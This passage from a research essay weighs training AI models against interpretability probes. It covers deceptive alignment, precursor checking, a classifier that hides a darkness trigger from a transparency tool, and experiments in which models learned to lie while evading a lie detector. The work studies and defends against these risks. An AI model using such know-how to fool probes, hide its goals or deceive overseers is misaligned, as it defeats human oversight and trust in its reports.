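The path argument also depends on how quickly deception arises. One commenter agreed with Hubinger on the condition that a model learns to deceive gradually, rather than suddenly becoming perfect at it. If the ability to deceive the overseer arrived within a few training steps, there would be no clumsy early stage to catch. Hubinger also notes that a model might be honest throughout training only because it has not yet thought of deceiving anyone. More time to think, or new information after release, could change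 that, so the overseer would also have to judge what the model might become.

### Checking for a precursor

The overseer's job is easier if it does not have to recognise deception. Hubinger suggests looking for something simpler that a model must have before it can become deceptive, and training against that. He calls this precursor checking. A commenter on the 2019 post reports that Hubinger came to prefer it to pseudo-inputs because the overseer can inspect the model for the precursor directly.

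His main candidate for a precursor is concern for reward beyond the current episode. An episode is one self-contained attempt at a task, such as solving a single maze. Suppose a model's goal is to reach green arrows, but training rewards it for reaching exits. If the goal covers only the current maze, the model gains nothing by pretending to pursue exits, because heading for the exit means giving up the arrow in that maze. If the goal covers every maze the model will ever face, it may reach more arrows overall by heading for exits during training, so that its goal stays intact, and going after arrows once it is in use.

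A myopic model does not care about later episodes. The overseer would inspect a model for signs that it cares about them, and training would penalise any the overseer found. Hubinger describes this as drawing a boundary around a large set of models that includes all the deceptive ones. It has to be easy to check whether a model is inside the boundary, and enough capable models have to lie outside it. Training would also rule out the many harmless models inside, in exchange for a simpler test.

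Hubinger does not think developers can count on reinforcement learning to make a model myopic, even though it usually rewards the model only for what it does within an episode. Training shows only that the model behaves as if it cares about one episode at a time. A model that has learned to value going through blue doors will probably also value blue doors in other episodes once it discovers they exist.

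The argument assumes that a model must care about later episodes to be deceptive. It also assumes that when the tool finds no such concern, the model has none, even after training has pushed the model towards that result. If both assumptions hold, that result rules out deception, even though the tool could never have detected deception directly.

Hubinger acknowledged that the first premise might fail. A model with a short horizon could cooperate with future versions of itself, and so act much like a model with a long one. A model might also become deceptive without going through the precursor. Hubinger was also unsure whether a model selected for myopia would learn the powerful long-term planning that some tasks need.

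A commenter on the 2019 post disputed the second premise. The commenter argued that adding the overseer's test to the loss might produce a model that really meets the test, but would otherwise make bad behaviour harder to detect and in effect train the AI to be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the test has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Developers would therefore face the ordinary problem of gradient descent overfitting to a signal, which he thought they could solve, rather than a model actively trying to trick them. A year later he still listed the risk of obfuscated models that pass "simply by virtue of having been optimized to do so".

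### Barnett's weakest link

Later in 2019 Matthew Barnett, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether transparency tools would help an overseer catch advanced deception at all. In his analysis the overseer cannot make sense of a model's weights, so a tool first turns them into something readable, such as a diagram or a summary in pseudocode. The overseer then decides from this description whether the model is deceptive:

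model m → description T(m) → verdict O(T(m))

The tool's description of the model has to be simpler than the model to explain anything, so the tool has to select what to leave out. Barnett assumes that the overseer is about as intelligent as the model but the tool is less intelligent. The model then only has to fool the tool, and the overseer's intelligence makes no difference.

He imagines an image classifier that recognises cars. Part of its program checks whether the scene is dark. This looks like a routine adjustment for poor lighting, so the tool omits it from the description as a minor detail. But the developers will use the classifier at night, and darkness is the model's signal to misbehave. The overseer could have understood why the check matters, but never learns that it exists.

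Barnett doesn't think a better tool would solve the problem either. A tool that could always identify which details mattered for deception could already detect whether the model was deceptive, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. Developers might do better to train a single system end to end as a deception detector. He compares this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake images and another is trained to detect them. If the second network receives only a report on odd shadows and bad lighting, the first only has to get those two features right to fool it.

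Barnett called his alternative the biggest weakness of his argument, because a human overseer can't be trained end to end. Another commenter asked what examples of deception a trained detector would learn from, and why what it learned would generalise to the real models it had to judge. Barnett also expected critics to reply that such a detector is itself a transparency tool, and said he had no objection to tools of that type. A deception probe is a small example of such a tool. His argument therefore applies most strongly to tools that summarise a model for someone else to judge, as relaxed adversarial training requires.

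Hubinger agreed that there was little hope of detecting a model that was already plotting against the tools. In his view, developers who have to decide whether an arbitrary model is deceptive have already failed. He thought the tools' purpose was to guide training so that it never produces such a model. Barnett found this too pessimistic about inspection, unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, but accepted that monitoring the path of training would greatly strengthen any guarantee.

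The reply removes the intelligent opponent from Barnett's argument, but the tool's description is still incomplete, and gradient descent can exploit the omissions without any understanding of the tool. If the description omits the check for darkness, the penalty never acts on that check, and training can keep it for as long as it helps with the ordinary task. If the tool detects one form of the check but misses another, the penalty favours the form that the tool misses.

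Making the overseer and its tools more capable may not be enough to fix this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by FAR.AI, points out that even AlphaZero, a game-playing program far better than any human, is highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average performance. An overseer that is excellent at judging typical models could then still misjudge others, and training could produce those models.

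### Robustness to training

The second premise of precursor checking requires a tool that is robust to training. In Hubinger's gold-coin example, if such a tool no longer detected that the model cared about gold coins, the model would really have stopped caring about them.

Hubinger's 2022 tech tree arranges the goals of transparency research in eight levels, three of which include this kind of robustness. The levels differ in how much of a model a tool can read, whether it still works on a deceptive model, and what developers can do with its readings.

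| What the tool can read | Inspect a finished model | Understand how training shaped it | Train on the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts of a model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Anything anywhere in a non-deceptive model | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Anything anywhere in a deceptive model | Level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Relaxed adversarial training needs level 6, which Hubinger described as the tipping point at which he would start to believe that solving alignment was within reach. A level 3 tool could ensure that one part of a model was safe, but developers need to know that no part is dangerous. Level 8 would be better still, because it would let them train the deception out of a deceptive model, but precursor checking is meant to make it unnecessary. If developers can reliably keep the precursor out of a model from the beginning, they never have to use the tool on a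 deceptive one.

An audit can't avoid the problem in the same way. Tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on non-deceptive models, and a developer can't use them to find out whether a model is deceptive. An auditor who suspects deception therefore needs a level 7 tool.

The case for training on the internals thus depends partly on level 6 being easier to reach than level 7. A level 6 tool has to withstand gradient descent, while a level 7 tool has to withstand a deceptive model. Hubinger guessed that gradient descent would be easier to withstand, because it is a simple process that works in small local steps, which researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model could be at least as intelligent as a person. Even without knowing how the tool worked, it could defeat an inspection just by changing how it thinks. For instance, it could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens,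 and only then reconsider. Hubinger suspected that people could learn to beat any lie detector that current neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it worked.

He also saw reasons why gradient descent might be harder to withstand. It has more direct access to a model's internals than the model does, and training generally uses far more computing power than running the model. Nanda's early intuition also supported this view. A model gets no feedback on how its thoughts appear inside it, so even a deceiver whose outputs gave nothing away might be easy to catch with interpretability tools. Training on the tools' readings provides that feedback.

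Researchers had made almost no progress even on level 3 when Hubinger published the tree in 2022. He thought level 3 depended on level 2, where they had only just begun to explain why particular mechanisms appear during training.

He proposed experiments that researchers could run without waiting for better tools. Language models contain components that copy earlier text, and researchers have a measure for identifying them. A researcher could train a small model until every such component appeared, by that measure, to do nothing but copy, and then check whether the model really relied on copying or had learned to do other things that the measure missed. Another early goal was to add a transparency measure to training and show that it definitely removed some feature that every model otherwise develops. Researchers have since begun to train models on the scores of probes, which are much simpler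 tools than level 6 calls for.

One commenter on the tech tree doubted that the lower levels would lead to the higher ones. They expected that tools robust to training would need a fundamentally different approach from tools that only inspect, and that understanding the training process would not help much. They thought a better foundation would be a reliable way to find the natural boundaries between a network's parts and to connect what is inside them with things in the world. They were also somewhat sceptical that robustness to training would be useful as an alignment strategy, even if researchers achieved it.

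Hubinger himself makes the proposal conditional on such tools. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the approach "little chance of working" if no method can make an acceptable model transparent enough to verify without making it much harder to find or much less capable. The path argument also needs a tool that is robust to training. Otherwise, training could hide the model's concern for later episodes instead of removing it, and the model could become deceptive while the overseer saw no sign of a problem at any step.

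## The case for using internals in training under conditions

Relaxed adversarial training depends on tools that nobody has built. Some researchers think developers could use today's simpler tools in training much sooner, if they choose carefully how the tools act on the model and keep other ways to check the result. These researchers disagree about which conditions would make this safe.

### Internals as one more proxy

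Neel Nanda begins his case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* by arguing that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the arguments, adds that optimising such proxies has worked fairly well so far. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI both reward answers that look good to a judge, and the survey describes the resulting models as helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts.

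The survey also mentions faults that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described in current models, such as overselling unfinished work and making failures less obvious. These are the faults one might expect if training had rewarded work for looking good. Another researcher, John Wentworth, thinks developers shouldn't reward good-looking output at all, because this fixes the visible problems and makes the rest harder to find. Nanda's point therefore shows that training on outputs raises the same problem as training on internals, but a critic can accept it and conclude that developers should do neither.

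He also wants to use internals because developers have to train models to behave well in unusual settings, where good behaviour is hard to specify exactly. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as acting for the right reasons, or behaving well for reasons that don't depend on being watched. Suppose two coding models both refuse to cheat, but one does so only because it has recognised that it is being tested. A grader that reads the code rewards them equally, while an accurate probe for "this is a test" could tell them apart. However, developers have few other ways to check for such traits, so they would lose the most here if training made the probe unreliable.

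Nanda thinks only experiments can settle how much damage training on internals would do, but he suspects it depends on the purpose of the training. Using internals to train a model to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's culture, would probably do little harm to audits. Using them to train against reward hacking might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general.

Spoiling the tools would probably do more harm now than in February 2026, when Nanda wrote that he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments experimental and did not think the assessments' conclusions depended on it. By December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was reporting that Anthropic needed interpretability for its present-day safety work. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving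 problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A commenter on Nanda's post challenged his view that refitting a probe during training is riskier than freezing it. The commenter set out three possible results of adding a probe to the loss:

- x: training removes the unwanted concept.
- y: training moves the concept, but a new probe can find it.
- z: training encodes the concept so that no probe of that type can find it.

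The commenter argued that a model that has once moved a concept in a way that a new probe can follow will probably do the same again, so refitting the probe would only take the same risk again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable", and that this will eventually destroy that property.

Both could be right, because the odds in each round can stay the same while the rounds add up. Suppose each round has a 3% chance of x, a 1% chance of z and a 96% chance of y, and that x and z are permanent. A frozen probe gives one round, which will most likely leave the concept in place but readable. If the developer refits the probe after every y, then after 100 rounds

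P(x) ≈ 74%, P(z) ≈ 25%, P(y) ≈ 2%.

Refitting makes removal far more likely, which fits Nanda's guess that refitting would make the technique more effective. It also raises the chance of an unreadable concept from 1% to about 25%, and a probe of that type gives the same clean reading for x and z. The long-run result depends on the ratio between the two, which nobody knows for a real model.

The commenter suggested going further by recomputing the probe from the model's current activations at every step, with the gradient flowing through that calculation. The probe would then follow any move, leaving z as the only way to evade it, and the commenter doubted that z would always happen. Researchers could test all three designs on a small model with a known bad habit by checking whether the habit still appears in the model's behaviour after the probe stops detecting it.

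### Giving training another way to fit the data

Nanda is most hopeful about methods that shape how a model generalises. If a model can do well on a task only by bypassing an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model can also do well in a way the developer approves of, bypassing the intervention only has to be harder than learning the approved way.

Emergent misalignment involves such a choice. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) only on code with security holes can make it malicious in general. The model has to learn to write insecure code to predict that data. A generally malicious character also fits the data but isn't necessary.

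Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method that Nanda helped develop, removes the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without them. Nanda reports that it seems to work to some extent.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied the same kind of edit on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They removed a single direction that represents a misaligned persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports their results for both low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

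| Fine-tuning method | Broad misalignment without the edit | Persona direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Full | 21.4% | 9.8% | No change |

The LoRA model still learned the narrow coding skill. The random control makes it likely that the persona direction itself mattered, but almost half of the misalignment remained after full fine-tuning.

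The edit is the removal described earlier, h′ = h − (w · h)w, with the persona direction as w. The later layers receive the same h′ whatever the value of w · h, so changing that value cannot change the loss, and

w · ∂L/∂h = 0.

Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to lower or raise the reading along w.

Because the concept can still move to another direction, developers need to know which directions the model would use to represent the unwanted lesson, and this can depend on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, LoRA moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. The cosine between the movement and the persona direction, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from +0.17 for the smallest LoRA to −0.10 for full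 fine-tuning. With a second, independent probe, the full fine-tuning result was positive, but the ordering was the same.

### Supplying the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. A persona vector v is the average activation over responses that show a trait, minus the average over responses that show its opposite. Developers add a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, h′ = h + εv, while the model trains on the suspect data, and stop adding it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself.

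A toy example shows how this works. Let a be the amount of the trait that the model supplies, starting at 0, and suppose the training text calls for 3. The loss is

L = (a + ε − 3)²

With no steering, training raises a to 3, and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 3, the text already fits, so a stays at 0. With ε = 5, training lowers a to −2, leaving the model with less of the trait than it started with. With ε = −3, where the developer steers away from the trait during training, a rises to 6.

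Drake and Eberstadt found something like the last case. When they steered a full fine-tuning run away from the persona direction, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering independently of Anthropic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights, on moderately or intensely "evil" answers. Another model then graded ten answers to each of 20 open-ended questions from 0 (no evil) to 100. Steering cut the average score from 34.3 to 1.3 after the moderate data, and from 91.7 to 33.3 after the intense data. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. When they trained an already intensely evil model further on the same data, its score was 61 points lower with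 steering than without.

The steering that protected the model could also stop it from learning useful things. Grant and colleagues wrote the evil answers entirely in capital letters to see whether the model could still learn a harmless habit from the same data. Without steering, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. With steering at the strength they used for the main results, only 50.8% was. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

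The gradients partly support the toy example. Without steering, the evil text pushed the activations further along the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed the push. When the researchers forced this part of the gradient one way or the other, the model acquired more or less of the trait, as they had predicted. But removing this part only weakened the protection, so something else must also contribute to the protection.

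### Auditing after steering or ablation

Neither method penalises a bad reading, so training does not directly reward misleading a probe. This is their main advantage over training on the probe's score. However, the evil and misalignment scores come from the models' answers, and an auditor would also need to know whether probes still work on the finished models.

There is some reason to be cautious even about the models' answers. When Grant and colleagues tested their steered models with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that differed from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared. Auditors who used only the new prompt would have missed most of it.

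*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem with three other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers use a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it afterwards. This resembles preventative steering, but with words. Some of the models showed no misalignment in standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. In many cases, the remedies reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present.

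Researchers could test whether steering or ablation harms later audits by training one model with the method and one without it. They would then use known cues to bring out the remaining bad behaviour in both models, fit a new probe to each and compare their accuracy. If the probe did worse on the model trained with the method, the method would have made the remaining behaviour harder to detect, even though training never used a probe's score.

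### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to turn such methods into a general way of training models. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guess and check, in which developers choose the data, train, test the result and try again. Under "intentional design", developers would use interpretability tools to see what each training example would teach the model, then decide which parts the model learns.

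Goodfire's example is a text that works through basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's mathematics and also make it always talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For feature i, it computes

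contribution of i = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is how active the feature is at a token, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. An automated system gives each feature a label in words. The breakdown of this one example includes mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

A person could then object to the pirate talk in plain language, and an algorithm would block the changes labeled as pirate talk. Goodfire also imagines a language model checking every update against a written constitution to decide which lessons to keep. This could give developers a chance to catch something like emergent misalignment before the model learned it, even if they hadn't anticipated it when choosing the data.

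Goodfire acknowledges that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model finds another way to learn pirate speech. Every sentence in the data is pirate speech, so the model cannot predict the text well without learning it somehow. The model could, however, learn to write the insecure code without becoming malicious. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient), meaning that an intervention should not oppose what the data teach. The company does not spell out its algorithm in the essay, but names CAFT and preventative steering among its inspirations. Preventative steering follows the principle by supplying the pirate speech during training, so that the model does not have to supply it itself.

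Critics replied that breaking up the gradient helps only if developers can identify and correctly interpret every part of it. Otherwise, selection continues through the parts they have not labelled or have misunderstood. Suppose the labelled features account for 95% of the push towards pirate speech, and the developer blocks all of them. If the effects add up, the remaining 5% will produce the same total push as the full gradient, but over 20 times as many steps. Goodfire itself says that its tools miss some of the structure in models' representations, and that the meaning of a component can drift during training.

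Supplying the trait could answer this criticism better than blocking it. If learning pirate speech no longer helps the model fit the data, the unlabelled parts of the gradient should not push towards it either. This would have to hold throughout training and for traits much harder to recognise than pirate speech. A developer could test it by training for far longer than usual and checking the model's behaviour for the trait without using the feature labels that guided the training. Goodfire says that some of its modified methods, including one that rewards a model using probes on a frozen copy, have held up under substantial training pressure.

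To avoid spoiling audits, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders might suit. Tests before release can be slower and use more compute, so they could include activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. Goodfire admits that the two sets may not be fully independent if all the tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses one near a frontier model (one of the most capable models).

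### Selling the method to frontier laboratories

One commenter on Nanda's post said critics objected mainly to Goodfire's expected business of selling frontier companies help with using internals in training. The commenter could see no other source for the more than $1.2 billion in future profits that the company's investors expected.

Nanda said he would be surprised if that were the plan. There are only about five possible customers, and they could rediscover the work themselves, so he doubted any would pay more than $25 million. Goodfire also could not do the hardest parts for them, which are making a method run on a laboratory's own systems and finding the right recipe for its model. He thought companies that fine-tune open models would be better customers, and pointed out that Goodfire already had clients for its scientific work. The commenter was relieved, but wanted to see who the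 customers would be.

Goodfire says it is not trying to build superintelligence and that its goal is scientific discovery, for which it studies specialised models in fields such as biology. It also says it wants its training methods to be relevant to frontier models and expects to publish much of its work. A frontier laboratory could therefore adopt the methods without becoming a customer, so Goodfire's choice of clients offers limited protection.

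### Byrnes's separate beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the usual objection to training language models on interpretability tools. He would make an exception if the tools became so good that no bad thoughts could escape detection, but he thinks this is unlikely. He defends the practice for a different kind of AI, modelled on the human brain.

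Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, argues that people already train on their own internals. Someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, even without seeing or hearing the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the person's learned model of the world. He thinks this doesn't quickly destroy the signal because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model,

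value of a plan = d · b

where b is how the belief system represents the plan and d is a list of learned desires. Errors in prediction update the beliefs, while rewards update the desires. An interpretability tool could read b and lower the reward for a deceptive plan. That would change d and make such plans less attractive, but would not directly change how b represents deception. In Byrnes's phrase, "the loop doesn't close".

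About a week later he added a correction. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, and only one triggers the tool. If the AI happens to try the other one, the reward will reinforce that choice. The AI could also reach an undetected plan gradually, through partial versions that earn some reward. The separation therefore stops the reward from directly creating a hidden form of deception, but not from selecting one that already exists.

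Byrnes does not think the arrangement is very robust in people either. He suggests that some autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, so overwhelming that they unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them. They may still understand that someone is angry, but in his terms, this accurate belief loses much of its connection to the reward.

Language models do not have this separation, since the same weights hold whatever beliefs and desires the models have. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits an update to chosen weights, so that rewards from the tool would change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such weights exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable. If they could, they would also have to check for indirect effects on beliefs, because an AI's desires affect what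 it pays attention to and so what it later learns. A researcher could train such a model against a probe and periodically test whether the probe still recognised planted deception.

Another commenter proposed keeping what the model learns in a human-readable form. An automated process would improve the model's prompt instead of its weights, and developers would read the final prompt before deciding whether to accept it. The prompt has to make sense to the model, which pushes the process toward clear writing. The approach assumes that people can understand the prompt as well as the model does, which may no longer hold for more capable models.

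### Training on the tool only once

A further proposal is to train on the tool only once, at the end, with no capability training during or after. The reasoning rests on an analogy with evolution. If a robot repeatedly removed the people with the most activity in the brain region for anger, people would eventually evolve to process anger in another region. But the remaining people would be less angry if the robot did this only once and evolution then stopped. Similarly, repeated capability training could keep producing new forms of bad behaviour, while repeated training on the tool would remove only the forms that the tool detected.

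The developer would also keep the version from before this last stage, run all evaluations on it and make it as widely available as the new one. The two could run side by side in high-stakes work. The earlier version would remain easy to inspect, and the new one should have no worse intentions than the earlier one. The proposal's author doubted that a company would shut down both if it caught the earlier version misbehaving.

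The comparison with evolution fits a single round of selection among finished models better than it fits gradient descent. A training stage of 1,000 steps changes the weights 1,000 times, and each change can build on the last, so the model could learn to evade the tool within that stage. Stopping capability training would also help because, with no task rewarding the bad behaviour, training would put less pressure on the model to keep it in hidden form, and removing it may be the easier change. But the developer would have to give up all later capability training, including small updates after release. To test this, researchers could plant a bad habit in a model, train against a probe for it once, and use known triggers to check whether the habit remained. They could then resume ordinary training on a copy and check whether the habit returned in a form the probe missed.

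### What developers should hold back

The argument resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed it using probes as rewards. People on social media accused the company of implementing the forbidden technique. One safety researcher replied that the technique is "not always forbidden", arguing that developers may train on internals if they still have another measure of alignment, uncorrelated with the tool, to check the result.

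Proponents favour using a probe's score as a reward rather than differentiating through the probe, which puts direct pressure on the model to rearrange its activations. Even with a reward, the model can learn to write deceptive text that the probe fails to flag. So the task should have an honest solution that the model can easily find, and the penalty for deception should be strong enough to make that solution the better choice. Researchers can check these conditions in a test environment where they know which solutions are honest, but the conditions are harder to confirm for an open-ended task.

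The same researcher thinks training on probes is safer than training on a model's written reasoning. After training on probes, developers can still check the model with probes they held back, which were fitted to other data or layers, or they can fit new ones. If training drives a plan out of the written reasoning and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. But the held-back and new probes may still share blind spots with the probes used in training.

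Keeping a measure out of training also may not keep it accurate. In early experiments with a coding model of about eight billion weights, training against one monitor sometimes made others that were never used in training less accurate. Developers would therefore have to show, for each pair of tools, that training on one does not damage the other. They could check for damage by running the held-back tool several times during training, but adjusting training in response would cause the slow leak Amodei warned about.

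## What happens when a probe's score becomes the reward

Both sides of this dispute make predictions about how training a model on a probe's score affects both the model and the probe. Experiments testing these predictions have had very different results. In one, the model became more truthful and the probes kept working. In another, the model lied in more than 90% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all the lies.

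### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In February 2026, Goodfire reported one of the most encouraging results. Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with about 12 billion weights, to make fewer false claims in long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Checking such answers takes a lot of work because a grader has to identify every claim and search the web for evidence. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a set of examples, then fitted probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

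The system uses four probes:

1. A localisation probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. If the chance is high, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
3. A retraction probe scores the responses that withdraw a claim.
4. A correction probe scores the responses that replace one.

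Only the retraction and correction probes supply rewards, so the two monitoring probes can serve as a partial check on the result.

The researchers expected retractions to be easier to learn than corrections, because a retraction only has to admit the specific error, while a correction also has to supply a true replacement. They therefore adjusted the reward to aim for about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The original Gemma also read each response and rated it for legibility and for staying on topic. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by both ratings, so a garbled response would earn little even if it scored well on the probe.

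Hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) fell by 58% in the full system, which generated 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Inserting its responses into the answer while the model was still writing contributed 35 points, and seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. The other 13 came from the responses fixing or withdrawing false claims. Untrained Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted responses. Training on the probes' scores helped, but much of the gain came from using probes as monitors.

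Without inserted responses, the trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not improve just by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The probes still worked on the trained model. When the researchers ran the monitoring probes on its activations, 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56–61% of the false claims. Training had put more pressure on the reward probes because it used their scores as the reward. The researchers tested these probes by using them to pick the best of 32 responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The two sets of picks fixed or retracted false claims about equally often. That comparison used a single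 training run, and Gemini's claim checks supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect both. Prasad and colleagues also warn that the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

### Reading the original model

Because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, the trained model could raise its score only through the text it wrote. The gradient shows why. Let y be a text, θ the weights of the model in training, π(y) the probability that this model writes y, and s(y, θ) the probe's score when it reads that model's activations. If a higher score is better, training tries to raise the average score, and the gradient of that average has two terms:

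average of s(y, θ) · ∇log π(y) + average of ∇s(y, θ)

The gradient of a probe's expected score has two terms. The first makes high-scoring texts more likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same text scores higher. A developer who differentiates through the probe uses the second term, while ordinary reinforcement learning leaves it out. Reinforcement learning compares attempts that usually come from the same weights, so their scores differ only because their texts differ.

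With a frozen copy, the score is s(y, θ₀), where θ₀ is the original weights. This score does not depend on θ, so the second term is zero. The frozen copy also protects the reward from accidental changes in the model's activations. Training can shift these activations as a side effect of learning the task, and a probe that read the shifted activations might gradually start to reward the wrong texts.

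The model can still learn to write text that misleads the original model, for example by adopting a style that the probe associates with good corrections. Using a frozen copy also loses some of the advantage of reading internals, because its activations can contain only what the original model can work out from the text. Suppose a model acquires a hidden goal during training and then denies having one. The original model never had that goal, so it may process the denial exactly as it would an honest one. To catch this lie, a probe would probably have to read the lying model's own activations, as in the earlier experiment with two models that both denied having a hidden goal. The frozen copy is much better suited to detecting factual errors, because the original model's activations often contain some information about whether a claim is true.

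### When an undetected lie pays

Gemma had no particular incentive to hallucinate. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a harder case, in which a lie receives a higher reward than the truth whenever the detector misses it.

DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an AI system running a smartphone app has a log entry showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

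Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear probe to 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. In their simulated labelling, an expert who prefers the truth reviews every answer the probe flags. A cheaper labeller handles the other answers and prefers the lie. An undetected lie has a reward R of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and the labels favour the lie with probability

P(lie preferred) = e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

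This gives about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%.)

The model learns from the labels by one of two methods and never receives the probe's score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reward model first learns to predict the labels. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those the reward model rates above the group's average. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the existing pairs of answers and writes none of its own during training.

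Cundy and Gleave mostly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lied in about 22% of its answers before this training. They examined three of the trained models closely:

| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception fell abruptly as detectors improved. Models answered most questions deceptively when the detector used in training caught less than about 70% of lies, but were mostly honest when it caught more than 90%. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

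The model lied in 93% of its answers even though the labels favoured the truth overall. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, the labels favour the lie in about 38% of pairs (0.57 × 12% + 0.43 × 73%), so a model that couldn't tell which lies would pass would have done better to tell the truth. The trained model must have learned something about which lies pass, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. A developer using the same detector at the same threshold would have found almost nothing wrong with either GRPO model, though one lied in 8% of its answers and the other in 93%.

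The detector still had some use, because many of the lies that evaded it scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. With GRPO, a model tries eight answers to each question and gets direct feedback on which ones the reward model scores highly, whereas with DPO it has to learn what evades the detector from one fixed pair per question. A more accurate reward model also made evasion easier. When they trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before GRPO began to produce honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

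### Limits on drift

Developers usually add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving too far from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the best possible model under this penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

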